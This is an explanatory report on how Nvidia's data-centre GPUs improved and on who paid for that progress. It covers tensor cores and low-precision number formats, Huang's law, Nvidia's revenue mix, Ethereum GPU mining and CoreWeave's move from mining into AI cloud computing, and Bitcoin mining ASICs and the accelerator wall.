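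Later tensor cores also handled shorter numbers, starting with 8-bit and 4-bit integers in 2018, then 8-bit floating-point numbers on the H100 in 2022 and 4-bit floating-point numbers on the B200 in 2024. Halving the bits usually doubles the speed. But a 4-bit number has only 16 possible values, so using one scale factor for a whole layer would cause large rounding errors in many weights. Nvidia's researchers tried giving each group of 16 to 64 numbers its own scale factor. Their test chip ran BERT with negligible loss of accuracy, and the scaling used only 0.8% more energy. Nvidia's 4-bit format, NVFP4, works on the same principle.

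By then, Nvidia's dies (single pieces of silicon) were already as large as chip-making machines can print. The B200 therefore joins two dies of that size through a link that carries 10 terabytes a second, fast enough for software to treat them as one GPU. The older K80 card also had two dies, but the link between them was slow. Large dies also have more defects, so Nvidia builds in spare cores. The H100's die has 18,432 cores for 32-bit arithmetic, but the cards on sale use 16,896 or 14,592 of them.

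Even a chip of this size can't hold a large language model. According to Dally's 2023 slides, one copy of GPT-4's weights takes 20 GPUs. GPUs that share a model must keep exchanging partial results, so the links between them can limit the speed of the whole group. A standard H100 server connects eight GPUs through NVLink, Nvidia's own high-speed link. The GB200 NVL72 connects 72 GPUs in one rack, each at 1.8 terabytes a second, according to *DL Efficiency Through Technology* (Dally, 2024). That is nearly a quarter of the speed at which each GPU reads its own memory. The rack's successor, the Vera Rubin NVL72, began shipping in the quarter to October 2026 and brought in $20 billion that quarter, according to *Nvidia's revenue hits $115.8 billion as Vera Rubin generates $20 billion* (Shilov, 2026).

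Scientific users have lost performance on calculations that need 64-bit precision. The H100 can do 67 trillion 64-bit operations a second, but the B300 of 2025 can do fewer than 2 trillion because Nvidia used the chip space for lower-precision arithmetic. Physics simulations that need 64 bits can still run on the B300, but much more slowly.

### How fast the chips improved

Del Sozzo and colleagues collected the specifications of 102 Nvidia data-centre GPUs, from the C870 of 2007 to the B300. They fitted each measure, Y, with an exponential curve, Y = αe^(βt), where t is the year. The yearly growth rate is then e^β − 1, and the doubling time is ln 2/β years. For 16-bit speed, β is about 0.48.

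| Measure | Growth per year | Doubling time in years |
|---|---|---|
| 16-bit speed | 62% | 1.43 |
| 32-bit speed | 51% | 1.67 |
| Memory size | 23% | 3.3 |
| Memory bandwidth | 23% | 3.4 |
| Price at release | 15% | 5.0 |
| Power rating | 5% | 15 |
| 16-bit speed per dollar | 41% | 2.0 |
| 16-bit speed per watt | 55% | 1.6 |

The speeds are peak figures for dense data. The study uses 32-bit speeds for chips without 16-bit circuits and tensor-core speeds once those exist, so its trend includes the jumps of 2016 and 2017. An earlier Epoch AI study put growth in 16-bit speed at only 36% a year, because it covered 170 devices of many kinds and counted tensor cores separately. Del Sozzo's figure better describes what data-centre customers were offered, but Epoch AI's may be the safer guide to future growth because the gain from introducing tensor cores can't be repeated.

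The two studies' estimates of growth in 16-bit performance per dollar are closer, at 41% and 30% a year, and Zheng's group found 43%. These figures are less certain than those for speed because Nvidia doesn't usually publish prices for its top chips and large customers negotiate their own. Del Sozzo's team had to leave out about a third of the GPUs for lack of a price.

Performance per watt improved faster than performance per dollar because power rose more slowly than price. Using less rounded growth rates than the table's, performance grew by a factor of 1.623 a year, power by 1.046 and price by 1.148, so performance per watt grew by a factor of 1.55 and performance per dollar by 1.41. Power rose slowly partly because a card in a standard server slot can draw only about 300 watts, and 60 of the 102 GPUs have ratings between 200 and 300 watts. Under such a limit, any extra speed has to come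 from better efficiency. The fastest GPUs use special power supplies to exceed the limit. Their power ratings grew by 9% a year, reaching 1,100 watts for the B300, while their prices grew by 23% a year.

No similar limit applies to price. HBM and larger dies cost more to make, and Nvidia's profit margin has also risen. Its gross margin was 35.4% in fiscal 2010 and 74.8% in the quarter to October 2026. At those average margins, a product that cost Nvidia $100 to supply would have sold for about $155 then and almost $400 now. Professional cards probably earned above-average margins in 2010, so the margin on data-centre GPUs has likely risen less.

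Memory bandwidth has grown much more slowly than arithmetic speed. In the time it takes to read one byte, the P100 can do about 26 16-bit operations and the B300 about 290. Multiplying large matrices can involve 1,400 operations per byte read, so memory need not limit its speed. Generating text for a single user involves only about one operation per byte, so the B300 is only roughly ten times as fast as the P100 at this task, even though its peak 16-bit speed is 118 times as high. Storing the weights in 4 bits instead of 16 would make the B300 up to four times faster still at generating this text.

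### Huang's law and its ingredients

At Nvidia's 2018 developer conference, Jensen Huang announced "a new law". GPUs had made molecular simulations 25 times as fast in five years, while Moore's law, in Huang's version, would have given a factor of ten. A writer at the magazine IEEE Spectrum soon named it Huang's law, as The Chip Letter's *There's a new law going on* recounts. (Huang has since stepped down as chief executive, according to Xinhua's *Nvidia's Q3 revenue surges 103 pct as AI demand drives growth* (2026).)

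The law now usually refers to peak speed on neural networks, at the lowest precision each chip supports. In 2024 Nvidia compared the P100, at 19 trillion 16-bit operations a second (21 trillion in other versions), with the B200, at 20,000 trillion 4-bit operations with sparsity. That is a thousandfold gain in eight years, or about 138% a year. Del Sozzo and colleagues object that the comparison covers only five chip generations and mixes precisions, and their own highest estimate is 73% a year. If both chips use dense 16-bit numbers, the B200 is 118 times as fast, a gain of 82% a year.

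Dally has broken down a similar gain by source, starting from the K20X of 2012, which did about 4 trillion 32-bit operations a second.

| Source of the gain | K20X to H100 | K20X to B200 |
|---|---|---|
| Number format | 16 times | 32 times |
| Complex instructions | 12.5 times | 12.5 times |
| Manufacturing process | 2.5 times | 3 times |
| Sparsity | 2 times | 2 times |
| Die size | – | 2 times |
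| All together | 1,000 times | 4,800 times |

(Dally rounds the last figure to 5,000.)

Cutting numbers from 32 bits to 8 gives a factor of 16 rather than 4 because a multiplier combines every bit of one number with every bit of the other. By Dally's figures, multiplying two 32-bit integers takes 3.1 picojoules and multiplying two 8-bit integers takes 0.2. The complex instructions are mostly those for tensor cores, and their factor of 12.5 is close to the drop from 31.5 to 2.2 picojoules. The split can't be exact, because tensor cores would be much less useful with 32-bit numbers. But manufacturing clearly contributed only about 10% a year. Most of the improvement came from changes that help neural networks and do little for other programs.

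Several of these sources are nearly used up. Precision can be halved only twice more, from 4 bits to 2 and then to 1. If each halving doubled the speed, the total gain would be fourfold, and a network might not work at such low precision. Dally sees more room for improvement in choosing which values the bits represent. Spacing those values logarithmically reduces the largest rounding error of a 4-bit number from 33% to 9% and turns multiplication into addition.

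More complex instructions offer even less room for improvement. Overhead now accounts for 16% to 21% of the energy used by a matrix instruction, so eliminating all of it would allow at most 27% more arithmetic for the same power. Sparsity could double the speed again if networks still worked with three of every four weights set to zero. Chips could also skip zeros among the inputs, but programmers have less control over where those zeros occur.

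Nvidia can keep making its GPUs faster by adding dies, but two dies use twice as much silicon, so computation does not become much cheaper. Dally's 2024 slides show a 5,000-fold gain in speed but only a 1,250-fold gain in energy efficiency, which implies that power use per GPU quadrupled.

Dally still expects roughly another tenfold gain in hardware efficiency from better sparsity, number formats and data movement. Del Sozzo's team doubts that the old growth rates will last. These views are compatible, because at a growth rate of 55% a year, a tenfold gain would be used up in a little over five years.

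### The P100 and the GB300

According to Epoch AI, the GB300 of 2025 costs about 5.5 times as much as the P100 did at launch, adjusted for inflation, and does about 200 times as many bit-operations per second. It therefore offers about 37 times the performance per dollar. The gain is very different on other measures. In the table below, the row with Epoch AI's figures compares the P100 with the GB300. The other rows compare it with the B300, which is the same GPU without Nvidia's CPU. The last column divides each gain by 5.5.

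| Measure | Gain in performance | Gain per dollar |
|---|---|---|
| Memory bandwidth | 10.5 times | 1.9 times |
| Dense 16-bit FLOP/s | 118 times | 22 times |
| Bit-operations per second (Epoch AI) | 200 times | 37 times |
| 16-bit FLOP/s with sparsity on the B300 | 237 times | 43 times |
| Dense FLOP/s at each chip's lowest precision | 740 times | 130 times |

On the B300, even the bit-operations measure depends on the number format. The chip performs 36,000 trillion bit-operations a second at 16 or 8 bits. At 4 bits it performs 14,000 trillion operations a second, or 56,000 trillion bit-operations, because Nvidia made 4-bit operations more than three times as fast as 8-bit ones instead of twice as fast. Only the 4-bit figure comes close to Epoch AI's 200-fold gain. A customer who needs 16 bits gets 22 times the performance per dollar, a gain of 41% a year over nine years. For work that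 depends entirely on memory bandwidth, performance per dollar rises only about 7% a year.

### From players' money to AI money

Nvidia's data-centre revenue first exceeded its gaming revenue in the quarter to July 2020, soon after the company bought the network-equipment maker Mellanox. Gaming then led again for a year and a half. Data-centre revenue has been higher in every quarter since the one that ended in April 2022.

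Gaming kept growing, but AI grew much faster. In the quarter to October 2025, gaming brought in $4.3 billion, as TweakTown's *NVIDIA's GeForce RTX and RTX AI PC revenue hits $4.3 billion* reports. That was 7.5% of Nvidia's revenue, while data centres accounted for 90%. A few months later, Nvidia stopped publishing a separate gaming figure. Our World in Data (2026) explains that the new "Edge Computing" category combines the old ones outside data centres, so it covers games, workstations and cars together. Nvidia recalculated its earlier quarters to match:

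| Quarter ending | Total revenue | Edge Computing | Share of total |
|---|---|---|---|
| April 2024 | $26.0 billion | $3.5 billion | 13% |
| April 2025 | $44.1 billion | $5.0 billion | 11% |
| April 2026 | $81.6 billion | $6.4 billion | 8% |
| October 2026 | $115.8 billion | $8.2 billion | 7% |

The October 2026 figures come from Nvidia's latest results and a summary of its filing, secwatch.observer's *Nvidia Q3 FY27 revenue $115.8B, up 103% YoY* (2026). Games now bring in about 5% of Nvidia's revenue, if they still make up about three-quarters of Edge Computing, as they did a year earlier. The GeForce business brought in 53% in fiscal 2010.

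Nvidia's revenue from outside data centres, including gaming, could no longer pay for its chip development. Operating expenses, which include research and development, were $9.2 billion in the latest quarter, $1 billion more than the entire revenue of Edge Computing, its business outside data centres. AI customers now pay for most of the new designs, and some of the resulting technology also goes into gaming cards. Since 2018, Nvidia's GeForce RTX cards have included tensor cores, which run neural networks that sharpen the picture in games.

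## Ethereum mining on graphics cards: a boom, a surplus and a move to AI cloud computing

Gamers and cryptocurrency miners both bought GeForce cards. Between 2017 and 2022, miners bought millions of graphics cards, mostly to earn ether, the currency of the Ethereum network. Ethereum keeps a shared record of transactions with no bank in charge, and until September 2022 miners competed to add to it. Each machine combined the latest transactions with a trial number and put them through a hash function, a calculation whose output looks random. If the output fell below a set threshold, the miner earned newly created ether. Nobody could predict which trial number would work, so a miner's income depended on the hash rate, the number of guesses per second.

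### A calculation limited by memory

Bitcoin's hash function is almost entirely arithmetic, so a chip built only for that function easily outperforms a graphics card. Ethereum's developers wanted to prevent this. Their function, Ethash, resists specialised chips by requiring access to a large dataset, according to the Ethereum Foundation's *ethereum.ethash*. The software derives a seed from the block numbers, expands it into a cache and uses the cache to generate the much larger dataset. By September 2022 the dataset had grown to just over 5 gigabytes, far too large to fit on the processor itself.

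For each guess, the card turns the trial number and the block's data into a 128-byte string, which determines a position in the dataset. The card reads 128 bytes there and mixes them into the string, and the result determines the next position. It does this 64 times, so each guess requires 8,192 bytes from memory. The card can't fetch them in advance because each position depends on the previous read. As CoinCalculators' *Ethash Algorithm* explains, memory bandwidth is therefore the limit, and not the speed of the arithmetic:

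hashes per second ≈ memory bandwidth ÷ 8,192 bytes

Nvidia's GeForce RTX 3070, a gaming card from 2020, can read 448 gigabytes a second from its memory, enough for 55 million hashes a second. Miners got about 60 million by running the memory faster than its rated speed.

A custom chip needs memory bandwidth too, so its advantage is much smaller. Ethereum Classic's *ECIP 1070* puts the gain over a graphics card at about 2 times for Ethash, compared with 50 times for Cryptonight, another mining algorithm. The document proposes replacing Ethash, so it is unlikely to understate the gain. In Thompson and Spanuth's model, a chip with a twofold gain needs a large market to cover the cost of designing it. A few companies sold specialised Ethash machines, but graphics cards remained competitive until Ethereum mining ended.

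Miners therefore paid for a lot of circuitry they didn't use. *ECIP 1070* lists the parts that a custom chip for its own algorithm could leave out, including the graphics pipeline and floating-point arithmetic. Neural networks need the floating-point circuits as well as the fast memory that miners wanted. Anyone with the right software could switch a card from mining to running neural networks the same day.

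### Two booms and a surplus

Ether cost less than $10 at the start of 2017 and nearly $800 a year later. Nvidia's gaming revenue rose by 52% year on year in the second quarter of fiscal 2018 and by 25% in the third. According to the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) order *In the Matter of NVIDIA Corporation* (2022), Nvidia had information that mining was a significant factor in this growth but didn't tell investors in its reports for those quarters. The SEC cited reports from sales staff, particularly in China, that miners were driving demand for gaming cards. Nvidia couldn't track which cards went to miners, but its employees had made estimates.

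Nvidia had also launched a line of processors just for mining, partly to protect the supply of cards for gamers. It counted sales of these processors outside gaming and disclosed that mining mattered to them. The SEC considered the omission worse because of this disclosure, which gave the impression that mining hardly affected the gaming business. Nvidia agreed to a $5.5 million penalty without admitting or denying the findings.

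The order doesn't include a figure for revenue from miners. Gaming revenue in the two quarters was about $720 million higher than a year earlier, an increase equal to 15% of Nvidia's total revenue for the period. Mining probably accounted for only part of that increase, since Nvidia's gaming business was growing anyway.

Ether lost more than 90% of its value in 2018. Miners stopped buying graphics cards, and shops were left with cards they had ordered during the boom. Nvidia almost stopped shipping some mid-range chips while shops sold them off. Its gaming revenue in the quarter to January 2019 was $954 million, 45% lower than a year before.

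The second boom began in late 2020, and Nvidia tried harder to separate miners from gamers. In February 2021 it announced mining-only cards without display outputs, some of which used chips from the older Turing generation, according to Tom's Hardware's *SEC Fines Nvidia $5.5 Million for Insufficient Crypto Disclosures*. It also began selling gaming cards that roughly halved their hash rate when they detected Ethash. The limits worked badly. Nvidia accidentally removed the first limit in a test driver it released, and by May 2022 miners had software that bypassed the limits on most cards. The mining-only cards brought in about $550 million in fiscal 2022, only 2% of Nvidia's revenue.

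### Did miners pay for research?

If mining had been an important source of research money, Nvidia's research budget should have suffered when miners left. Its annual reports show nothing of the kind (all figures in billions of dollars):

| Fiscal year | Total revenue | Gaming revenue | Research and development |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2017 | 6.9 | 4.1 | 1.5 |
| 2018 | 9.7 | 5.5 | 1.8 |
| 2019 | 11.7 | 6.2 | 2.4 |
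| 2020 | 10.9 | 5.5 | 2.8 |
| 2021 | 16.7 | 7.8 | 3.9 |
| 2022 | 26.9 | 12.5 | 5.3 |
| 2023 | 27.0 | 9.1 | 7.3 |

Nvidia's research spending rose after both mining booms, even though its gaming revenue fell. In fiscal 2020 gaming revenue fell by 12% and research spending rose by 19%; in fiscal 2023 the figures were 27% and 39%. Profits from the booms may have made it easier to keep spending, and nobody knows how many gaming cards went to miners. But the mining sales Nvidia could identify were small. At the company's average gross margin of about 65%, the mining-only cards sold in fiscal 2022 would have brought in about $360 million in gross profit, or 7% of that year's research spending.

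Mining had a more obvious effect on other buyers. In 2021 gaming cards often sold for twice their list price, though shipping and production problems, pandemic demand for gaming PCs, and people buying cards to resell also contributed, according to Tom's Hardware. Much of the extra money went to resellers and shops, so it couldn't fund chip design. Students and small laboratories that used gaming cards for neural networks had to pay the higher prices too.

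Large AI companies were better protected. Samsung made the chips for Nvidia's gaming cards of that generation, while TSMC made the A100, so miners weren't competing for the same production lines. Mining seems to have raised prices and confused Nvidia's planning more than it improved the company's chips.

### The fleet that Ethereum released

On 15 September 2022, Ethereum replaced mining with a system in which owners of ether put up their holdings as a deposit and take turns adding blocks. In the last weeks of mining, the network made about 900 trillion guesses a second. Dividing this by the number of guesses one card makes per second (its hash rate) gives the number of cards, and multiplying that by the card's peak speed gives the computing power of the fleet. The result depends on the type of card, so the table shows it for three cards, assuming in each case that every miner used that card.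 The RX 580 is an AMD card from 2017, and the other two are Nvidia cards from 2020. Speeds are for dense 16-bit arithmetic with 32-bit running totals where the card has tensor cores.

| Card | Hashes per second | Cards in the fleet | Peak FLOP/s per card | Equivalent in A100s |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RX 580 | 30 million | 30 million | 6 trillion | 0.6 million |
| RTX 3070 | 60 million | 15 million | 41 trillion | 2.0 million |
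| RTX 3080 | 100 million | 9 million | 60 trillion | 1.7 million |

The A100, the main data-centre GPU of the time, has a peak of 312 trillion FLOP/s. Miners used a mixture of old and new cards, so the fleet probably had the computing power of around a million A100s, give or take a factor of two. This estimate is somewhat too high, because custom machines did part of the mining and some cards moved to smaller currencies such as Ethereum Classic. For comparison, the Megatron-LM researchers used 3,072 A100s in 2021 to test training a model with a trillion weights.

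The fleet's memory bandwidth is easier to estimate because it hardly depends on which cards miners owned. At 8,192 bytes per guess, 900 trillion guesses a second require 7.4 × 10^18 bytes a second, equal to the combined bandwidth of 3.6 million 80-gigabyte A100s. Ethash favoured cards with high memory bandwidth, so the fleet had more bandwidth relative to its arithmetic capacity than a data centre did.

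### Why it couldn't train large models

The first obstacle was each card's limited memory. Training usually takes about 16 bytes per weight, because the card must hold the weight, the correction to it and several running averages. A card with 8 gigabytes can therefore hold at most 500 million weights, and fewer in practice, since it must also store intermediate results. GPT-3, OpenAI's language model from 2020, has 175 billion weights. Storing these values for all of them would take at least 350 such cards, compared with 35 of the 80-gigabyte A100s.

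Splitting a model over hundreds of cards only works if they can exchange results quickly, and mining rigs were very poor at this. A mining card only had to receive a short description of the next block and occasionally send back a winning number. Miners therefore connected each card to the motherboard with a cheap extension cable that carried about 1 gigabyte a second. An A100 can send 300 gigabytes a second to neighbouring cards over NVLink.

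Even a model small enough for one card would have trained slowly on many. Suppose each card holds a copy of a network with 300 million weights and processes 4,096 tokens at a time. At six operations per weight and token, this takes an RTX 3070 about half a second if it reaches 40% of its peak speed. All the copies then have to average their corrections, for which each card sends about 1.2 gigabytes. That takes:

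- 0.004 seconds over NVLink
- 1.2 seconds over the cable in a mining rig
- 96 seconds over a home internet connection that uploads 100 megabits a second

Cards training a model together in one mining rig would spend most of their time waiting for data from each other. Cards at different sites would wait almost all the time, and Ethereum's miners were scattered over garages, warehouses and containers around the world. Training methods that exchange corrections less often can reduce the waiting, but they don't give the cards more memory.

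The cards could still do work that fits on one card and needs little communication, such as rendering film frames or running small neural networks. Stable Diffusion, an image generator that runs on an 8-gigabyte gaming card, came out only three weeks before Ethereum stopped mining. But Nvidia's licence for its GeForce software allowed data-centre use only for blockchain processing, so a company with a warehouse of GeForce cards mining ether could not legally switch them to running neural networks. Selling the cards to gamers was the obvious choice for many miners.

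### CoreWeave

The best-known company to move from Ethereum to AI is CoreWeave. According to Fortune (2024), its founders were three commodities traders whose mining hobby grew into a business. They formed the company in September 2017 as The Atlantic Crypto Corporation, renamed it CoreWeave in December 2019 and launched a cloud platform in 2020, renting out GPUs by the hour. CoreWeave's *Prospectus*, published in March 2025 for its public share sale, says that the mining business ended in September 2022, the month Ethereum stopped needing miners. By then CoreWeave had been running its cloud for about two years.

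How much it still depended on mining is less clear. The Block's *CoreWeave previously mined Ethereum* (2025) puts mining at $9.7 million, or 61% of the $15.8 million that CoreWeave earned in 2022. But the prospectus treats mining as a discontinued business and reports it separately, so the $15.8 million appears to be cloud revenue alone. If mining brought in $9.7 million on top of that, its share was 38%. Either way, the business that replaced it was soon a hundred times larger:

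| | 2022 | 2023 | 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Revenue | $15.8 million | $229 million | $1.92 billion |
| Spending on equipment | $72 million | $2.9 billion | $8.7 billion |
| GPUs at year end | 17,000 | 53,000 | 250,000 |
| Data centres at year end | 3 | 10 | 32 |
| Active power at year end | 10 megawatts | 70 megawatts | 360 megawatts |

Very little of this can have come from mining hardware. Even if all 17,000 GPUs CoreWeave had at the end of 2022 were old mining cards, they would make up only 7% of the number it had two years later, when most of the fleet were H100s and other chips of that generation. Money from mining didn't pay for the new chips either. In 2022 the discontinued mining business contributed about $6 million in cash, including anything CoreWeave got for its equipment, while the company spent $72 million on equipment for the cloud.

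The sites were mostly new as well. CoreWeave's three data centres in 2022 had less than 3% of the power it used in 2024, and it leased most of its space from other companies. AI customers also needed liquid cooling and networks that Ethereum miners would not have installed. According to the prospectus, a single cluster of 32,000 GPUs may require 600 miles of fibre-optic cable and 80,000 connections. CoreWeave did later turn to mining sites on a large scale, but they belonged to another company, Core Scientific. Blockspace's *Cloud computing startup CoreWeave guns for public markets* (2025) reports that by early 2025 CoreWeave had contracted 590 megawatts at six Bitcoin mines that Core Scientific was converting, some of them still under construction.

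CoreWeave mainly brought experience from mining to its cloud business. Its staff knew how to buy GPUs in bulk and keep thousands of them running, and the prospectus mentions their experience in managing the risk of changing power prices, a natural skill for former commodities traders. The company also had a relationship with Nvidia, which became its customer and investor. CoreWeave was among the first cloud companies to offer H100s in large numbers. Its history of buying Nvidia's cards may have helped it get them, though Nvidia also had reason to support a cloud company that, unlike Google and Amazon, wasn't designing its own chips.

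CoreWeave bought most of its hardware with borrowed money. It first signed contracts, usually for two to five years, that required customers to pay whether or not they used the GPUs. Customers typically paid 15–25% in advance. CoreWeave then ordered the chips and borrowed against both the chips and the promised payments. In 2024 it took on $7.0 billion of debt through these and other loans. The arrangement relied on a few very large customers. Two of them accounted for 77% of revenue that year, with Microsoft alone accounting for 62%. Fortune (2025) counted this concentration among the warning signs in the filing.

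CoreWeave is now far larger, but it still loses money. In the third quarter of 2026, it had revenue of $3.66 billion, up 168% from a year earlier, and a net loss of $709 million, according to EconoTimes' *CoreWeave Revenue Surges 168% as Net Interest Expense Drives $709 Million Loss* (2026). Interest cost $846 million, or 23% of revenue. Customers have signed up for about $132.5 billion of future services, and CoreWeave plans to invest $37–39 billion in 2026, nearly three times the year's expected revenue.

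CoreWeave's shares lost more than 40% in October 2026 amid fears of an AI bubble, according to trend's *CoreWeave übertrifft Umsatzprognosen deutlich* (2026), and then recovered slightly after the company's results. CoreWeave has ruled out new unsecured debt for now. An analyst quoted in Dina's *CoreWeave forecast rises as it rules out new unsecured debt for now* (2026) calls the company "a structurally challenged business".

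## Bitcoin mining chips: hardware that cannot run neural networks, and the teams and sites that could move

Bitcoin mining machines can't run neural networks, unlike the chips Ethereum miners owned, although few Ethereum miners switched to AI. When a Bitcoin company signs an AI contract, it removes mining machines to make room for GPUs. News about "miners moving into AI" can give the false impression that the same machines are being reused.

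### What a mining chip does

Bitcoin miners search for a winning number as Ethereum miners did, but they use a different hash function, SHA-256, and apply it twice for each guess. *The Evolution of Bitcoin Hardware* (Taylor, 2017) describes how SHA-256 takes in 512 bits at a time and scrambles them in 64 rounds. Each round adds 32-bit whole numbers, rotates them and combines them bit by bit. Rotating 10010110 by two places, for example, moves the last two digits to the front and gives 10100101. A guess takes a few thousand such operations, none of which is a multiplication.

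Most mining chips lay out the rounds of SHA-256 one after another in silicon. With each clock cycle, every guess moves on by one round and a new one enters, so the chip finishes one guess per cycle. Fixed wires carry the output of each adder to the next step. The chip has no program to rewrite, so nobody can combine its additions into a multiplication. It takes in a description of the block and sends back a winning number, with no way to load a network's weights or read out a sum.

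A Bitcoin mining chip also has almost no memory. Each round of hashing needs to store the 512-bit input and a 256-bit running result, or 96 bytes, so the 128 rounds of a double hash need about 12 kilobytes. A small language model with 7 billion weights needs 14 gigabytes at 16 bits per weight. Miners who built their own circuit boards kept memory and data connections to a minimum because they only added cost.

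Taylor estimated that the Bitcoin network of July 2017 had the hashing power of 3.2 billion high-end GPUs. But Bitcoin ASICs perform no floating-point operations, so their FLOP/s and their performance per dollar for AI are both zero.

### From CPUs to ASICs in four years

Bitcoin mining began in January 2009 on ordinary CPUs, and a fast six-core Intel model reached at most 33 million guesses a second. The first public mining software for Nvidia GPUs appeared in September 2010. In June 2011 miners began to use field-programmable gate arrays (FPGAs), chips whose circuits the customer can rewire after manufacture. The first ASICs followed in January 2013. Their process sizes, given in nanometres (nm), are labels for manufacturing generations, and a smaller number means denser transistors.

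| Hardware | Type in use from | Guesses per second | Power | Guesses per joule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPU (AMD Radeon HD 7970) | 2010 | 675 million | 200 watts | 3.4 million |
| Board with four FPGAs | 2011 | 860 million | 39 watts | 22 million |
| 130 nm ASIC (ASICMiner) | January 2013 | 330 million | 2.5 watts | 130 million |
| 55 nm ASIC (BitFury) | mid-2013 | 2.5 billion | 2 watts | 1.25 billion |
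| Machine with 189 16 nm ASICs (Bitmain Antminer S9) | mid-2015 | 13.5 trillion | 1,323 watts | 10 billion |

The best 16 nm chips reached about 14 billion guesses per joule. Taylor calls this 8,000 times as efficient as a GPU, but his own figures for speed and power give a factor of about 4,000. Efficiency has since improved by roughly another factor of eight. MiningBoard's *Bitcoin mining hardware* lists a current Bitmain machine at about 9 joules per trillion guesses, or 110 billion guesses per joule. (The site puts the total gain since 2013 at 827,000 times, but its starting value is a thousand times too high, so the real gain is about 830 times.)

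Miners used FPGAs only briefly. The FPGA board in the table cost nearly twice as much as the GPU for the same guessing rate, and its owner needed a year or two of lower electricity bills to make up the difference. ASICs arrived before many owners had recovered the extra cost.

The first Bitcoin ASICs needed surprisingly little money. *Bitcoin and The Age of Bespoke Silicon* (Taylor, 2013) describes an industry that early Bitcoin users organised and financed themselves. ASICMiner, founded in July 2012, raised about $160,000 by selling shares online and had working boards by the end of January 2013. Butterfly Labs needed about $500,000 for masks, the templates for printing a chip's circuits, and took more than $250,000 in advance orders on the first day. Avalon sold over a million chips at about $8 each. In Thompson and Spanuth's model, a specialised chip that gives a hundredfold speed-up needs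 a volume of at most 83,000 to break even.

Their owners had to earn back the purchase price quickly. About every two weeks, Bitcoin adjusts the threshold to match the number of guesses the whole network makes, so each machine's share shrinks as others join. Up to 2017, guessing correctly became 13.7% harder every two weeks on average. In its first three months, a machine therefore earned 57% of all the bitcoins it would ever earn. This gave miners a strong reason to want chips made with the newest manufacturing process as soon as they could get them.

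### The accelerator wall

Mining chips have been doing the same calculation since 2013, which makes them a good test of how much design can still add once a chip is fully specialised. Fuchs and Wentzlaff (2019), in *The Accelerator Wall*, tried to separate the effect of design from the effect of better transistors. They measure design by what they call the chip specialisation return:

chip specialisation return = gain in performance ÷ gain expected from the transistors alone

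The top half of the fraction comes from published speeds. The bottom half needs an estimate, because makers of specialised chips don't always say how many transistors they use. Fuchs and Wentzlaff fitted a curve to the data sheets of 1,612 CPUs and 1,001 GPUs:

transistors = 4.99 billion × (A/N²)^0.877

Here A is the chip's area in square millimetres and N is the process size in nanometres. Doubling the area gives only about 84% more transistors, because designers find it harder to fill a large chip completely. Other curves give estimates of how fast the transistors switch and how many can work at once within the chip's power limit.

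From the first 130 nm mining ASIC to the 16 nm ones of 2016, guesses per second per square millimetre of chip rose 510-fold. Better transistors alone would have given a 307-fold rise, so design contributed a factor of about 1.7 (510 ÷ 307). The contribution of design didn't grow in the last two years of that period.

Most of the design gain had come earlier, with the move from programmable chips to ASICs. The best ASICs made about 600,000 times as many guesses per square millimetre as an old AMD CPU, and roughly a thousandfold of that gain was already present in the first ASICs. Little room for improvement remained after that. Computer Architecture Today, a blog by chip researchers, describes mining as a "confined" domain, where the calculation is fixed and the obvious circuit is already close to the best one. ASICBoost, the main later improvement, gave a one-time gain of 20%.

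The study found a similar pattern for video and games, but not for neural networks:

| Chips | Gain in speed | Factor due to design | Further gain in speed projected at 5 nm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bitcoin ASICs | 510 times | 1.7 | 2–20 times |
| Video-decoding ASICs | 64 times | below 1 for the fastest | 3–130 times |
| GPUs running games | up to 16 times | 1.0–1.6 | 1.4–2.5 times |
| FPGAs running AlexNet | 24 times | up to 6 | 2.1–3.4 times |

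A factor below 1 means the newer chips got less performance out of their transistors than the oldest chip did. The projections span a wide range because Fuchs and Wentzlaff fitted two curves to the past data. Performance keeps rising in proportion to what the transistors can do on one curve, and only with the logarithm of that on the other.

Neural networks did better because researchers were still finding new ways to compute them. One FPGA design, for example, used a mathematical shortcut that reduced the number of multiplications needed for AlexNet's small image filters. Fuchs and Wentzlaff expected such gains to level off as the field matured.

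Neural networks tolerate shorter numbers, so AI chips can gain from using them. Mining chips can't, because a hash with a single wrong bit is useless. By Dally's count, shorter numbers gave Nvidia a far larger gain than better manufacturing did. Fuchs and Wentzlaff would attribute more of Nvidia's gains to manufacturing, because they count every added transistor as part of it. Once numbers can't usefully be made any shorter, AI chips will probably depend on better manufacturing about as much as mining chips do.

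Fuchs and Wentzlaff were wrong about the date of the wall, though. They took 5 nm to be the last manufacturing generation, but foundries have since moved on to 3 nm and 2 nm. They projected that mining efficiency would stop improving at 24–82 billion guesses per joule, and Bitmain's current machine exceeds that range at 110 billion. Newer transistors probably account for the difference, in which case it doesn't count against their main finding.

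### Did miners pay for new manufacturing processes?

Mining chips owe much to better transistors, but there is little evidence that miners' orders helped foundries develop them. Until 2014, miners were catching up with processes that others already used. The first 28 nm mining chips came out in October 2013, but the GPU they were replacing, AMD's Radeon HD 7970, was also a 28 nm chip.

From 20 nm onwards, miners were among the early customers for new chip processes. *ASIC Clouds* (Magaki, Khazraee and colleagues, 2016) reports that mining companies used TSMC's 20 nm and 16 nm processes "as they came out". TSMC may have welcomed these orders, because small chips full of identical circuits are a fairly safe first product for a new production line. But the orders were too small to have been decisive. The paper puts the revenue of the entire Bitcoin mining industry at $563 million a year in April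 2016, and much of that went on electricity, while TSMC invested about $10 billion that year.

### Bitmain and Canaan try to make AI chips

The engineers who designed mining chips could design other kinds of chips, and the two best-known Chinese makers of mining machines both tried AI. Bitmain introduced its Sophon BM1680 in November 2017. The chip did about 2 trillion 32-bit operations a second, half as many as Nvidia's K20X of 2012, but used far less power. Later Sophon chips were mainly for running trained networks, for example to recognise people and vehicles in video.

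AI never became a large part of Bitmain's business. In the first half of 2018, mining machines brought in more than 90% of its revenue. Then the price of bitcoin collapsed, and Bitmain's two founders fought for control of the company. Sophgo, a separate company with ties to one of the founders, Micree Zhan, continued the work on AI chips. In 2024 TSMC stopped supplying Sophgo after a chip it had made for Sophgo was found in an AI processor from Huawei, which is under US sanctions. Sophgo denied doing business with Huawei, but the US government added it to its export blacklist in January 2025.

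Canaan, which makes the Avalon machines, released the K210 in 2018, a small, cheap chip for recognising images and speech in cameras and household devices. In June 2025 Canaan announced that it was closing its AI chip business. The unit brought in about $0.9 million in 2024 but accounted for 15% of the company's operating expenses.

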